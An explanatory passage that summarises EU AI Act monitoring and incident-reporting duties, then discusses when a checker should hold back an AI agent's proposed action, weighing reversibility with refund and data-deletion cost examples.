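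The European Union's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (2024) requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to use it to evaluate whether the systems still comply with the AI Act. This could reveal a cumulative breach that no single log entry would show.

The European Union's *Article 73* (2024) requires providers to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. It therefore can't wait until it rules out every other cause. But the 15 days start only when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so they don't limit how long it can go unnoticed. National authorities must also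 notify the European Commission of any serious incident immediately (European Union, 2024).

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers some delayed harms because it includes harms that a system leads to "directly or indirectly". The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on reporting such incidents, quotes this wording.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act's timetable in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national arrangements were late. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, as in hiring, and the later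 one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. An ordinary shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

### When waiting is worth the cost

A checker can let an act go ahead and judge it later, or hold it back until more evidence arrives. For the kettle shop, the sensible course is to send the promise on 3 March and check for the payment on 11 March. Holding the message for a week would make the customer wait without making the refund more likely. A late refund is also easy to repair, and the bank's records will still exist.

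Delaying an act is worthwhile when the evidence is likely to change the decision and a mistake would be hard to undo. Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete the only copy of some old customer call recordings. There is a 5% chance that the company will need them for a court case, and its lawyers will know in a month. Storing the recordings for that month costs $50. If the company deletes them and then needs them, it loses $20,000.

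| | Average cost of deleting now | Cost of waiting a month |
|---|---|---|
| No other copy exists | 5% × $20,000 = $1,000 | $50 |
| Another office can supply a copy for $300 | 5% × $300 = $15 | $50 |

The chance of a mistake is the same in both rows, but waiting makes sense only when the deletion is irreversible. The agent could also move the recordings to a folder that deletes them after 30 days, so it can keep working while the company has time to object.

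When harm is irreversible, a later review can still find the cause, punish someone and improve the rules, but it can't restore what the victim lost. So a checker has to decide before the act, and it should require more evidence or a smaller risk than it would for a repairable harm such as a late refund. The same goes for harms that a company could repair in principle but probably won't, because the logs will be gone or the company may have closed.

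Refusing to act can also be irreversible. If a patient will die within a week without an untested drug, waiting a month for trial results isn't the cautious choice.
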